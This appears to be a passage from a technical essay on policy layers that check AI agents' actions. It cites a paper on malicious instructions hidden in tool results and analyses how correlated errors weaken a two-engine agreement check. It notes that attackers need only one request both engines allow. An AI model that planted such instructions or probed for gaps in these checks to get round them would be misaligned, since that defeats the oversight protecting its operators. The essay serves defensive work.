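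Zou and colleagues note that a malicious instruction inside a well-formed tool result breaks no rule that an ordinary operating system enforces, so their own layer also interprets the agent's intentions and memory. Agent frameworks would connect to that layer through adapters, and someone would still have to translate each framework's events correctly. The paper's stated contributions are a diagnosis, a design, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems. It does not list an attack on Microsoft's toolkit, so its argument is more about what the toolkit's architecture permits than about how often agents get around it.

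### Two engines that must both agree

A team worried about a single faulty core can run two different engines and allow a request only if both allow it. Suppose each engine wrongly allows one forbidden request in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that both allow a given forbidden request is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If they make exactly the same errors, the chance remains 1 in 1,000 and the second engine adds nothing. Between these extremes, even a small correlation matters. If e is the error rate and ρ the correlation between the engines' errors, the chance that both are wrong is

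e² + ρe(1 − e).

With e = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 1 in 10,000. The second engine then reduces wrong permissions by a factor of about 10, instead of the 1,000 expected if errors were independent. Independence is a strong assumption, because the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs.

Wrong denials increase because either engine can block a request. If each wrongly denies one legitimate request in 1,000, together they wrongly deny up to two in 1,000. If a company's agents make 10,000 legitimate calls a day, that means up to 20 wrong denials instead of 10. The increase is smaller if the engines often deny the same requests, and there is none if they always do.

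These rates describe ordinary traffic, not inputs an attacker chooses. An attacker needs only one forbidden request that both engines allow, and a rate of one in a million doesn't show whether such a request exists.

The choice of engines affects how often they make the same error. OPA and Regorus can run the same Rego files, so nobody has to translate the policy, but both will reproduce any mistake in it. Using Rego and Cedar requires two versions of the policy, which can expose a mistake in either version but also creates more disagreements for people to investigate. Either way, each engine should have its own adapter where possible, because a shared adapter that drops a file's path can cause both engines to decide wrongly.

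The toolkit's .NET package can already take decisions from Rego and Cedar policies as well as its own rules. A team that does this should test that a denial from any of them is final, whatever conflict strategy it has chosen. ACS binds only one policy to each point, so running two engines at the same point would require additional code.

Before letting a second engine block requests, a team can run it alongside the first and log the disagreements. The team can then estimate how many more requests the second engine would wrongly deny, and will have a list of requests to investigate.
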